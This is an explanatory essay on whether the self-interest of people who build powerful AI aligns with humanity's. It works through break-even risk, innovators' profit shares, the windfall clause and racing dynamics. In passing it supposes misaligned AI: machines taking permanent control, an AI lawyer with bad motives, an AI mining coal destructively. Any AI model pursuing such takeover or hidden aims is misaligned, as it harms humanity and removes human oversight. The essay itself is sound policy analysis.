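# Do the interests of people who invent very powerful technology coincide with humanity's?

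## The question and the terms it needs

People who develop a new technology usually gain money and reputation if it works, while strangers suffer much of the harm if it fails. Courts, insurers and regulators exist partly to bring developers' interests closer to everyone else's, often by making somebody pay after the harm is done. Nobody can be made to pay afterwards if a technology kills everybody. But the inventor would die too, so some people conclude that the inventors of a sufficiently powerful technology want what humanity wants. Nuclear weapons, particle colliders and genetic engineering all raise versions of this question, and most of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence. In this debate, "inventor" means anyone whose decisions bring the technology into being, including researchers, founders and funders.

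In the simplest case, an inventor has finished a machine and can either switch it on or leave it off for good. If she switches it on, it will either make everyone far better off or kill everyone, herself included. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a similar choice between launching superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than people) at once, with some chance that everyone dies immediately, and never launching it. He objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play gives up little, whereas everyone now alive will die of something if the machine stays off. He prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who must decide between a dangerous operation and the danger of going without it.

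### The coincidence argument

The case for trusting the inventor with this choice does not depend on her being kind. It needs only narrow self-interest, which means a person's concern for her own length and quality of life, wealth, power and standing, leaving out any concern for others. The argument has four steps:

1. The possible outcomes are extreme: either a very large improvement in human life or an existential catastrophe. (A claim of fact.)
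2. Extreme outcomes reach everyone, the inventor included. (A claim of fact.)
3. So the inventor gains if humanity gains and loses if humanity loses. (An inference from 1 and 2.)
4. So a self-interested inventor chooses as humanity would wish. (An inference from 3.)

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance because machines take control and never give it back.

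Evidence could overturn either claim of fact. The claim that outcomes are extreme leaves out everything in the middle. Forethought's essay series *better futures* starts from the idea that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still end up with a future far short of what was possible. The claim that extreme outcomes reach everyone is more secure for extinction than for benefits. Extinction reaches the inventor by definition if she is still alive when it comes. She might not be, since according to AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), there are many scenarios in which an AI catastrophe would arrive decades after the decisions that caused it. A benefit can be very large without reaching everyone, let alone reaching everyone equally.

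If both claims are true, step 3 follows, but step 4 does not follow without further premises. Two people who are certain either to prosper together or to die together can still disagree about how large a chance of death is worth taking for the prosperity. Step 4 also assumes that the inventor judges the odds correctly, which is a separate factual claim not included in the four steps.

### One downside, two uses

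People on opposite sides of the debate appeal to the inventor's own death.

Some people reassure the public by claiming that inventors' interests coincide with humanity's. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, describes this reassuring view and responds to it. The argument is that AI would need frightening abilities before it could take over, small catastrophes would come before large ones, and no one wants to die, so people will stop building stronger systems in time.

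Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made a similar argument in reverse in September 2026. He said it made no sense to him for the people building AI to claim that it might end the world, and that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. He seems to assume that nobody would build something they truly expected to kill them. Huang also offered a commercial reassurance, quoted in Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance*, that Nvidia's success is "directly connected" to safe deployment and that its value would fall otherwise. This is a fair point about faulty products, which customers can punish, but it adds little about extinction, which would leave no customers to do so.

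Some of the people Huang had in mind do claim to believe in the danger. Tom's Hardware quotes Evan Hubinger, who formerly led the Alignment Science organisation at the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him and finds the laboratories' conduct badly inconsistent with such estimates. These people may be insincere, but they need not be. A patient can believe that surgery is dangerous and still agree to it because she wants what it offers, and a person who thinks the benefits of AI are large enough can build it for the same reason. Huang's inference fails because self-interested people sometimes accept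 a serious risk of death.

US Vice President JD Vance reached a different conclusion that month. He took the warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to be sincere, and replied, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Vance did not mention the developers' own deaths in the remarks that NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* reports, but he assumed that people who see a danger in their own work can simply hold back.

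Others use the shared downside to warn the inventors themselves. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that there is no real incentive to race "if the prize is mutual death". She compares dangerous AI to eating sand. People eat hardly any sand, even without a treaty, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest and everybody knows this. Grace thinks that if AI were bad enough for each person who might build it, spreading good information could achieve much of what people usually expect from international agreements. She makes an exception for irrational people and people with unusual values.

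Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, address the warning mainly to governments. They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and argue that racing to build it first serves no actor's interests, "including the likely winner". They argue mostly from self-interest rather than morality. For much of the paper they grant that the winner could dominate everyone else, but they argue that haste still makes it more likely that the winner loses control of its own system, or that a frightened rival starts a war to prevent the victory.

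The reassurance is hard to reconcile with the warning. If inventors would never gamble with their own lives, as the reassurance predicts, there is no point in warning them not to. The obvious explanation is that some inventors do not see the danger. That would justify the warning but undermine the reassurance, because a danger they do not see will not restrain them.

### Three senses in which interests can coincide

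Both uses rely on the word "coincide", or something like it, and the word is imprecise. In its weakest sense, the inventor's interests coincide with humanity's when the same outcomes are good for both and the same outcomes are bad for both, compared with leaving the machine off. Step 3 of the coincidence argument establishes only that their interests coincide in this sense.

In a stronger sense, their interests coincide only if the inventor and humanity rank all the outcomes the same way. Suppose the machine, if it works, could either make everyone ten times richer or make most people twice as rich and the inventor a thousand times richer. Everyone prefers both outcomes to the present. But a selfish inventor prefers the second, and most other people prefer the first.

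Step 4 needs more than agreement on the ranking, because a ranking shows which outcome is better but not by how much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view they oppose with a table of payoffs, in which a country gets 4 for racing while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back while its rival races. They ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to show that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, the pattern that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. But the inventor at the switch faces a gamble, and whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others.

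So in the strongest sense, interests coincide only when the inventor and humanity would accept the same gambles. The usual way to assess a gamble is by its expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Give extinction a value of 0 and success a value of 100, and suppose that switching the machine on carries a 30% risk of extinction. The expected value of switching it on is then

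0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70.

Suppose the inventor, who is restless and in poor health, values life as it is at 40 on this scale, while other people typically value it at 80. They agree about what is good and bad, and they all rank success highest and extinction lowest. But switching the machine on has a value of 70, which is more than 40 and less than 80, so the inventor switches it on when the others would have left it off.

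The inventor and everyone else differ in their break-even risk, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still has positive expected value for a given person or group, with gains and losses measured from the present state. The inventor's break-even risk is 60%, and everyone else's is 20%. Step 4 can therefore be true by luck, because everybody would want the machine on if its risk were 10% and off if its risk were 70%. The inventor and the public disagree only when the actual risk lies between their two break-even points.

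A more realistic model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, includes the option of waiting and gives the same kind of split. Humanity runs some risk of extinction every year without superintelligence, deploying it carries a one-off risk, and safety research reduces that one-off risk over time. If the yearly background risk is 0.1% and the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, humanity maximises its chance of survival by waiting until the deployment risk is about 1%. A government that cares mainly about its own survival, and fears a nuclear war that most of humanity would live through, faces a higher yearly danger and so has less reason to wait. If that danger is 1% a year, its best choice in the model is to deploy once the risk has fallen to about 9%. Because the model treats every success as equally good, the government and humanity disagree only about how much risk to accept when deploying.

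Publishing safety research may therefore raise the chance of extinction. Suppose that a new technique cuts the deployment risk from 12% to 6% and its discoverers publish it. The technology is now safe enough for the selfish government to deploy, but still too dangerous for humanity to want it deployed.

### What pulls break-even risks apart

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. AI Impacts treats extinction risk as an externality: most of the harm of extinction falls on others, so a person who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. In one of its examples, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that endangers humanity. She is not narrowly selfish, since she values humanity's future highly, but she values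 it less than ten times as much as her own career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to her than losing a tenth of her career. Calling off the project would severely damage her career, so she deploys the model.

An inventor acting only "for private gain" ignores the deaths of eight billion other people, but she also ignores their cures and their extra income. If each of them stood to gain and lose exactly what she does, ignoring them would not change her choice, because the total for everyone would be her own net gain or loss multiplied by eight billion. This is the strongest form of the coincidence argument. An externality makes the inventor too reckless only when her share of the gain, relative to what she stands to lose, is larger than other people's.

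Grace's essay describes a small game in which the shares are extremely unequal. Two players hold ten units of wealth each. One of them can pay one unit to build a dangerous technology, which either destroys everything or lets the builder take all the other player's wealth. With a 50% chance of destruction, building has an expected value of minus one for the builder, so a selfish player refrains if the other does. At 40%, the expected value is plus one, and the builder breaks even at 45%. The other player loses ten units whether the technology destroys everything or not, so no level of risk, however low, makes the project worthwhile for him.

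The sum for humanity also depends on whether it includes only people already alive, as in Bostrom's paper, or people who may be born later as well.

Diminishing marginal utility can make an inventor more cautious. It means that each further unit of a good, such as income, adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. An extra $10,000 a year matters far more to someone who earns $10,000 than to a billionaire. Bostrom cites work by the economists Hall and Jones, who found that as societies grow richer, the value of further consumption falls rapidly while the value of extra years of life stays high, so richer societies spend a larger share of their income on health. If the same is true of individuals, a wealthy inventor has little to gain from more money and a comfortable life to lose. Where the prize is mainly income, her break-even risk may then be lower than other people's, in which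 case she would leave the machine off at some levels of risk that they would accept.

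## How much of the benefit reaches the inventor

How much an inventor gains depends on how much of her technology's value she keeps. With ordinary inventions she keeps only a small share, and other people get most of the value through lower prices, better products and ideas they can copy. An invention seldom earns much unless people find it useful, which gives some support to the claim that inventors gain when humanity gains, though not necessarily equally.

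### What innovators keep

The best-known estimate, from the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), is that innovators in US businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are the profits firms earn by capturing the returns from innovation. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it may be able to leave its price alone and keep the saving as profit, but if competition forces the price down, customers get the saving instead. Nordhaus used this relation between productivity, prices and profits to estimate the innovators' share.

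The share is so low partly because it shrinks. By Nordhaus's estimate, an innovator captures about 7% of the gain at first and then loses roughly a fifth of her remaining profit each year, while the public's gain continues. A rough calculation shows how the two figures combine. If the public gains $1 a year for ever and future money loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, the whole stream is worth 1 / 0.10 = $10 today. A profit that starts at 7 cents and shrinks by 20% a year is worth 0.07 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about 23 cents. The innovator's share is then

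0.23 / 10 = 2.3%.

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of the value. The alchemist in the title presumably expects to get rich by turning lead into gold but forgets that gold will be cheap once everyone can make it.

Other researchers have found larger shares by measuring different things. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used data on US firms to separate two effects of a firm's research on other firms. Firms that work on similar technology learn from it, and firms that sell competing products lose customers. The learning outweighed the losses, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*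 (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) added data up to 2015 and estimated that additional research spending returns 58% to society and 14% to the firm, so the firm gets about a quarter of the total return.

Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) describes Myers and Lanahan's study of small firms that received research grants from the US Department of Energy. For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other firms and inventors produced three more. Innovation Growth Lab takes this to mean that the original innovators capture 25% to 50% of the technological value of their work.

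The estimates don't really conflict, even though a quarter is more than ten times Nordhaus's 2%, because they measure different things. Nordhaus compared profits with the total value of decades of productivity growth, including what consumers gained. Lucking and colleagues looked at outcomes for firms, and Myers and Lanahan counted patents, so both probably miss much of what consumers gain. By all these estimates, people other than the inventor get at least half of the value.

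Some of an innovator's profit comes at other people's expense. Lucking and colleagues call the sales that a firm's new product takes from its rivals "business stealing". If business stealing were common enough, firms would spend more on research than is good for society, as countries do on weapons in an arms race. In their data, business stealing is smaller than the benefit from shared knowledge. Across US industry, research that pays the innovator usually benefits others too, though a particular innovator can get rich mainly by taking sales from rivals.

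Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate how large the total benefit is, whoever receives it. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves that year's research budget, about 2.7% of national income. But in every later year it is 1.8% poorer than it would have been, because growth is running a year late. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 1.8% is worth 0.018 / 0.05 = 36% of one year's income today. Each dollar of research therefore returns

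0.36 / 0.027 ≈ $13.30.

This estimate is on the high side because it attributes all growth in income per person to research. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90. If we instead include the cost of all the new equipment needed to use the ideas, it falls to about $4. Even at these lower returns, there is plenty of benefit left for people who had no part in the research.

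### A trillion dollars a year

Suppose a technology is worth $1 trillion a year to the world. If one person owns it and keeps 2% of that value, roughly the share Nordhaus estimated, she receives $20 billion a year. The remaining $980 billion, divided among the other 8 billion people, averages $122.50 each, so she gains about 160 million times as much money as the average person.

Few inventors own all of what they build. A founder with a tenth of the firm would receive $2 billion a year, and an engineer with one share in every 100,000 would receive $200,000. Even the engineer would gain about 1,600 times as much as the average member of the public. That average is misleading, because some people would gain thousands of dollars and others might lose their jobs.

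The owner's share could be well above 2% if the technology is very powerful. Innovators lose their profits largely to imitators, and an inventor with a long enough lead may have no imitators for years. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why profits from AI might go to a few firms. Automation could shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who are already a small group. Digital industries tend to favour large firms, and an AI system that can apply what it learns in one field to another would further favour companies that hold data from many fields. The paper adds that economists are far from agreeing about this. If what AI systems learned transferred poorly between fields, for example, each industry might have its own monopoly. If the owner in the example kept half the value, she would receive $500 billion a year and everyone else would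 receive an average of $62.50.

Economists usually treat the innovator's small share as a reason to subsidise research, because a firm that keeps a quarter of the benefit will turn down many projects that are worthwhile for society. The reasoning changes when a project might kill everyone, because the owner who keeps 2% of the money if the technology works suffers only one eight-billionth of the deaths if it fails. If success brought only money, and another dollar were worth as much to her as to anyone else, she would accept far more risk than other people would.

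### When everybody is rich

A defender of the coincidence argument can reply that dollars are a poor measure of what the inventor gains. A billionaire gains little from another billion dollars. Many of the best things a powerful technology could provide are also non-rival, so one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Jones and Summers give the example of calculus, which mathematicians invented in the seventeenth century and people have used ever since without using it up.

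Most of the benefits Bostrom expects from superintelligence are of this kind. He imagines doctors curing Alzheimer's by regrowing lost neurons, and treating cancer without the side effects of chemotherapy. He also thinks superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons. No amount of money can buy a cure for Alzheimer's today, because nobody has one. If the inventor's machine finds a cure, she benefits as any other patient would, and the knowledge can benefit everyone. The same is true of longer life, which may be the largest gain. So although the inventor gets far more money than other people, the money may be a small part of what success is worth to her.

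Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and entertainment. For 7.6 billion people, this would take a world output of about $6 quadrillion a year, 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how one adjusts for price differences between countries. World output would have to double about six times, which would take about two centuries at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once computers can run emulations of human brains.

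In that economy, 2% of world output would be $120 trillion a year, more than the whole world produced in 2017. It is hard to imagine one person spending that much on herself, so giving some of it away would barely reduce her welfare.

Bostrom and colleagues build on this thought with the idea of resource-satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can largely satisfy. Wanting every human being to have enough to eat is such a value, but wanting as much land as possible is not. As the world gets richer, it can satisfy more resource-satiable values with a tiny fraction of its output. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid makes little difference. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its income would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, giving 0.1% instead of nothing would make an enormous difference, and giving 10% instead of 0.1% might matter much less.

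Their other example is a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While her country is poor, she allows factory farming. If it becomes rich enough, she discourages factory farming because doing so costs so little. A planner who does not care about animals at all never discourages it. They conclude that in a world that rich, avoiding a complete lack of altruism matters more than raising the average amount. They call the small amount of generosity required "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

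The coincidence argument is supposed to work for a purely self-interested inventor. An inventor who cares even slightly about strangers will probably share a fortune too large for her to use, but a larger fortune gives an inventor who does not care about them no new reason to share it. The argument from abundance is therefore fairly convincing for inventors with ordinary human sympathy, which most probably have, but it does not show that self-interest is enough.

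If everyone shares in the abundance, a farmer who earns $1,000 a year would get the cures and $40,000 a year, while a billionaire inventor would gain little beyond the cures, because extra money matters less to someone who is already rich. The inventor could therefore be more cautious than the farmer. To justify the usual worry that inventors will accept too much risk, one has to identify something they would gain that others would not.

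### Prizes that others cannot share

Status is one possible example of an interest that no fixed amount of resources would satisfy. Narrow self-interest includes concern for one's own standing, which depends on comparison with other people. A machine that could cure everyone's diseases still could not make everyone famous, because being famous means being better known than most people. Economists call such goods positional. Making the world richer does not create more of them, and people who already have everything money can buy may care about them more than others do. An inventor who wants above all to be the most important person in history has an interest of this kind.

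Inventors surely differ in how much they care about fame. Wanting fame can also make them careful, because they don't want to be remembered for a disaster. This gives an inventor a reason to avoid accidents that survivors would blame her for, but no additional reason to avoid extinction, which would leave nobody to remember her.

The value of power also depends partly on how much others have. Bostrom and colleagues think that typical people have rapidly diminishing marginal utility in power. They suggest that most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no power at all. This seems right for most people, but less obviously so for those who choose to lead the development of a very powerful technology, some of whom may want power over others for its own sake.

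Being first also matters because an inventor with a close rival may care a great deal about private rewards that would otherwise seem trivial next to a cure for cancer. The argument from abundance compares a world with the machine to a world without it. In that comparison, the shared benefits are most of what she stands to gain. Suppose instead that a rival will finish an equally good and equally dangerous machine one year later. If she waits, she still gets the cures and the safety a year late, but she loses the profit, the credit for the invention and her place in history. Her decision then affects only one year of the shared benefits but all of the private rewards.

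The owner of a non-rival good can also refuse to share it. Knowledge of a cure can benefit everyone at once, but a patent or a trade secret lets its owner decide who gets the treatment and at what price. Suppose 100 million people have a disease and each treatment costs almost nothing to make. Ten million of them can pay $100,000, and the other 90 million can pay only $500. If the owner has to charge everyone the same, a price of $100,000 brings in $1 trillion and a price of $500 brings in $50 billion. A selfish owner has the cure herself and isn't harmed by other people's illness, so she charges $100,000 and leaves 90 million people untreated.

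She would do better still by charging the poorer patients $500 and the richer ones $100,000, and everyone would be treated. Companies can sometimes do this, as when they charge less in poor countries. Prices also tend to fall when patents expire and competitors arrive, which is partly why Nordhaus's estimate is so low. But benefits can take a long time to spread. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the wealth from steam power, railways and mechanised factories went at first to only a few countries and individuals, and that industrial wealth remains very unevenly distributed. If one AI developer stayed far ahead of the others, competition might not bring prices down at all.

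Protection against global disasters is harder to withhold than medicine or income. An inventor who prevents a nuclear war or a pandemic protects almost everyone, including people who never paid her. The claim that others share her largest gains is therefore stronger for this kind of protection.

### The windfall clause

One way to make sharing more likely is for developers to promise it before they are rich. EA Forum's *Windfall clause* credits Bostrom with the original idea, and O'Keefe and colleagues worked it out in detail. A firm that adopted the clause would make a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became extremely large compared with the world economy. They suggest treating annual profits of at least 1% of world output as a windfall. The rates in their illustrative version rise in steps, like income tax:

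| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in that bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing firm whose estimated profits reached the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that would have reached the third.

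The owner in the earlier example would also owe nothing, because her $20 billion is only 0.02% of world output, rounded to $100 trillion. If she somehow kept the entire trillion, her profit would be 1% of world output, and she would owe 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion. That is a little over a dollar for each person in the world.

The clause matters more at higher levels of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would pay nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion and 20% on the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion. That is roughly $60 a year for each of 8 billion people, and the firm would keep more than $4.5 trillion. A firm whose profits reached half of world output would donate about 44% of them and keep an amount equal to 28% of world output. These donations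 could do a great deal of good, but even at the clause's highest rate the firm's owners would remain far richer than everyone else.

Firms might have selfish reasons to sign the clause. The expected cost is low, because windfall profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory would win goodwill from customers, find it easier to recruit researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, and face less risk that a government would seize its business. Bostrom and colleagues add that agreeing to share would work like insurance. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would prefer a certain moderate share of the wealth to a small chance of nearly all of it, so developers who are unsure of winning have a reason to agree. This reason weakens as one developer pulls ahead, because a likely winner needs insurance less. In 2020 the clause was only a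 proposal, and it is unclear whether any developer had adopted one by 2026.

The clause applies only to profit. A firm that signed it would keep the fame and the credit for being first, and could still charge more for a cure than most patients can afford.

The clause also wouldn't make an inventor much more careful. O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to always have an incentive to earn more, so that the clause does not discourage innovation. And if the inventor already has more money than she can use, losing a tenth of it hardly affects her welfare, so her break-even risk stays almost the same. The people who receive the donations have more to gain from success than before, so their break-even risk rises. If the inventor was willing to accept more risk than they were, the clause would narrow the disagreement mainly by giving them a reason to accept more.

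## What follows from the fact that the inventor can die too

The prospect of her own death might make an inventor more careful, whereas sharing the profits would do little. She can't insure herself against extinction or pass her share of the harm to anyone else. If she thinks the technology will probably kill her, she has a reason not to build it even if she cares only about herself.

### Eating sand

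Grace compares building dangerous AI to eating sand, in reply to people who see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Treaties help when people gain by cheating, but anyone would refuse to eat sand even if she were alone in the world. Grace also points out that nobody builds machines to spread caviar on roads. People leave many possible machines unbuilt because they are useless, and they have even more reason not to build one that kills its owner.

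If building the technology means certain death, having rivals doesn't change whether it makes sense to build it. In the deadliest version of Grace's two-player game, building uses up one unit and always destroys everything, including the ten units that each player owns. If the other player refrains, a player loses eleven units by building and none by refraining. If the other player builds, she loses her ten units anyway, and would lose an eleventh by building too. Refraining is better in both cases. Grace calls this a suicide race, and *The Hopium Wars* uses the same name for a contest between the West and China to build AGI. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser.

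The argument may not even have to persuade many people. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow AI development a good deal, though she says she has little evidence for this.

She limits the comparison to a danger that arrives "within our lifetimes" and makes AI a bad bet for each individual. That limit contains several conditions. The inventor has to know about the danger, and it has to be large compared with what she hopes to gain. It has to arrive while she still has a good deal of life to lose, and she must have no way of surviving it. Finally, her refusal has to make the catastrophe less likely. Most of this fits into one product:

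expected personal loss = (fall in risk if she refuses) × (chance that she is alive and unprotected when the catastrophe comes) × (value of the life she would then lose).

A selfish inventor refuses to build if this loss is greater than what she would gain by building. She can only use her own estimates of the loss and the gain, so the danger deters her only if she knows about it.

### When her own death does not deter her

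Fear of her own death won't restrain an inventor who wrongly thinks the risk is zero. Better information could change her mind, but people do not always act on information, even when their own health is at stake. In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace said that before 2020 she would have expected almost everyone to put on good masks at the start of a serious pandemic. When Covid came, many people refused to wear masks, and others took years to switch to more effective ones. This is imperfect evidence, since the danger to healthy young people was small and some of them may have judged that a mask wasn't worth the trouble.

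People often accept small risks of death, such as when they take jobs in logging or deep-sea fishing. The risk they will accept depends on what they get in return. Grace acknowledges that few people think AI means near-certain death. She reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, and on Hear This Idea she roughly estimated a 19% chance that AI destroys the world. At such odds the comparison with sand is much weaker, because sand has no benefits. Many cancer patients would eat sand if it had an 80% chance of curing them and a 20% chance of killing them.

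Delay also weakens the deterrent. Suppose an inventor is 50 and expects to live another 30 years. A catastrophe tomorrow would take all 30 of them, but a catastrophe in 20 years would take only the last ten. If she values each year of life 3% less than the year before it, those ten are worth about a quarter as much to her as all 30. She would probably lose nothing from a catastrophe in 40 years, because she would already be dead. Meanwhile she could enjoy whatever the technology brought her. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI system that pursues coal mining aggressively. It could make money for a mining company for years before it gained enough resources and control to mine coal to a destructive degree.

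The inventor would die if humanity went extinct, but she might survive other catastrophes. A pandemic or a nuclear war could kill most people and spare an inventor with a well-stocked shelter on a remote island. If the shelter would save her half the time, a 20% chance of catastrophe gives her only a 10% chance of dying. Believing in the shelter makes her bolder, even if it wouldn't work. An existential catastrophe could also happen without killing anyone. If machines took control permanently but treated the people then alive tolerably well, the inventor might live to 90 in comfort.

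An inventor who is already dying has little to lose. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should, for their own sakes, want superintelligence earlier than the young and healthy do, because they are less able to wait for the odds to improve. Somebody with six months to live who hopes superintelligence will cure her is risking those six months for a chance at decades more. Bostrom adds that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer to wait. That is a common and powerful reason for caution, but it comes from concern for someone else, so it doesn't support an argument based on narrow self-interest.

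The deterrent also fails if refusing would make almost no difference. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes how the choice might look to a researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and has an offer from OpenAI. She believes that if she declines, OpenAI will probably destroy the world anyway, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would do it. If she accepts, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime. If her refusal would lower the risk from 50% to 49.999%, and she values her own life at $10 million, the reduction is worth $100 to her. She can fear the technology intensely and still have almost no selfish reason to turn down the job. Governments may reason similarly. A Lowy Institute article describes a "suicide region" in which states race despite a high chance of catastrophe because they regard certain defeat as worse.

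These weaknesses can each be modest and still add up to a lot, because they multiply. Take a 50-year-old inventor who believes that her machine carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, to arrive in about 30 years. She thinks there is an even chance that someone else would build it if she refused, an even chance that she will still be alive when the catastrophe comes, and a one in five chance that her shelter would save her. By refusing, she lowers the chance that the catastrophe kills her by

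0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

By then she would have perhaps a quarter as many years left as she has now, so in expected years of life lost, the risk is equivalent to a 1% chance of dying today. She might well accept that for a large enough reward, even if she wants to live and understands the danger.

### The client and the developer

Grace was also the main author of the AI Impacts page on incentives, which appeared four months before her essay on slowing down AI. The page explains why knowing about the danger might not be enough. The sand comparison applies where building is bad for each individual, but the page describes two people for whom building isn't bad.

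The first person needs a lawyer and can use an AI system for $100 or hire a human for $10,000. She believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives, and that humanity is gradually losing control of its future as people hand more resources to such systems. She cares about this, but her own choice would add very little to the problem, and avoiding that small contribution would cost her another $9,900.

The page gives no figure for how little she contributes, so suppose that a billion purchases like hers would together cause the catastrophe, and that each contributes equally. She would choose the human lawyer only if she valued humanity's future at more than $9.9 trillion ($9,900 × 1 billion). If she considers only her own death, and values her life at $10 million, her purchase does her one cent's worth of harm. But if a billion people reason this way, each saves $9,900 and loses a life worth $10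 million. They would all be far better off if nobody could buy the AI lawyer, even though each has a selfish reason to buy it.

The second person is the developer with a 1% chance of deploying the model that endangers humanity. Let her career be worth 1 to her. She values humanity's future at less than 10, so deploying the model costs her, in expectation, less than

0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

AI Impacts describes the damage from calling off the project only as a "huge hit" to her career. Deployment is the better choice for her if the hit is larger than a tenth of her career, so the example holds even if the damage is much smaller than "huge" suggests. If calling off the project would end her career, she would refuse to deploy only if she valued humanity's future at more than 1 / 0.01 = 100 careers. The threshold would be 50 careers if she lost half of her career, and 5 if she lost a twentieth.

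The example does not count the developer's own death separately. Suppose the rest of her life is worth another five careers to her. She would then lose the equivalent of up to 15 careers in an extinction, so a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of up to 0.15 careers. At that risk, her own death gives her only a weak reason to hold back, and she still deploys the model unless calling off the project would do very little damage.

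But she would be making a mistake if she considered each model on its own. Suppose that every later model also carries a 1% risk, and that calling off the project would end her career whenever she did it. Deploying today's model then saves her career only if she also deploys the later ones. Suppose too that she values humanity's future ten times as much as her career, leaving her own death aside. Ten models carry a combined risk of about 9.6%, an expected loss of 0.96 of a career. With eleven, the expected loss is 1.05, more than the career she is protecting. So if she expects to face more than ten such decisions, she should stop at the first, even though comparing one model's expected loss of 0.1 with her career's value of 1 would lead her to deploy every time.

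Another advantage of stopping early, which Grace mentioned on Hear This Idea, is that it is probably easier to slow down a technology before particular people expect to make piles of money from it next year. An early researcher who changes subject loses a few years of work, while a founder about to launch a product may lose a fortune and so needs a much stronger reason to stop.

### One death among billions

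An inventor who would die in the catastrophe bears the same risk as everyone else, but only a small part of the total harm. In a population of eight billion, a 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a selfish inventor would count only her own share, which is a tenth of one death.

That alone does not make her reckless, because she ignores other people's gains as well. A captain, for example, might be able to reach port a week early by sailing through icebergs. If the ship sinks, she drowns with a thousand passengers, and her own death is a tiny part of the disaster. If she and the passengers are equally eager to arrive and equally afraid of drowning, she can choose the route entirely for her own sake and still choose the one they would have chosen. But if the owner has promised her a large bonus for arriving early, she will accept a greater risk of sinking than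 they would.

Both people in the AI Impacts examples have a private gain, like the captain's bonus. The client keeps the whole $9,900 and the developer keeps her career, while billions of people share the danger, so both take risks that others would want them to refuse. An inventor would get no such bonus from a cure for ageing that reached everyone. If she were selfish and built the machine only to get the cure, she might be making a terrible bet, but it would be the same bet for everyone whose age, health and tastes were like hers.

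### Warning people who are in a hurry

Selfish people who want the technology fast often want it because they expect to die. Grace describes this temptation with some sympathy. If AI could bring very long and happy lives, a short delay would be fine for future generations, but people alive now might die just before the benefits arrived. The warning that AI might kill them is meant to counter this temptation, but whether it succeeds depends on how dangerous AI is and on whether the alternative is to build it later or never.

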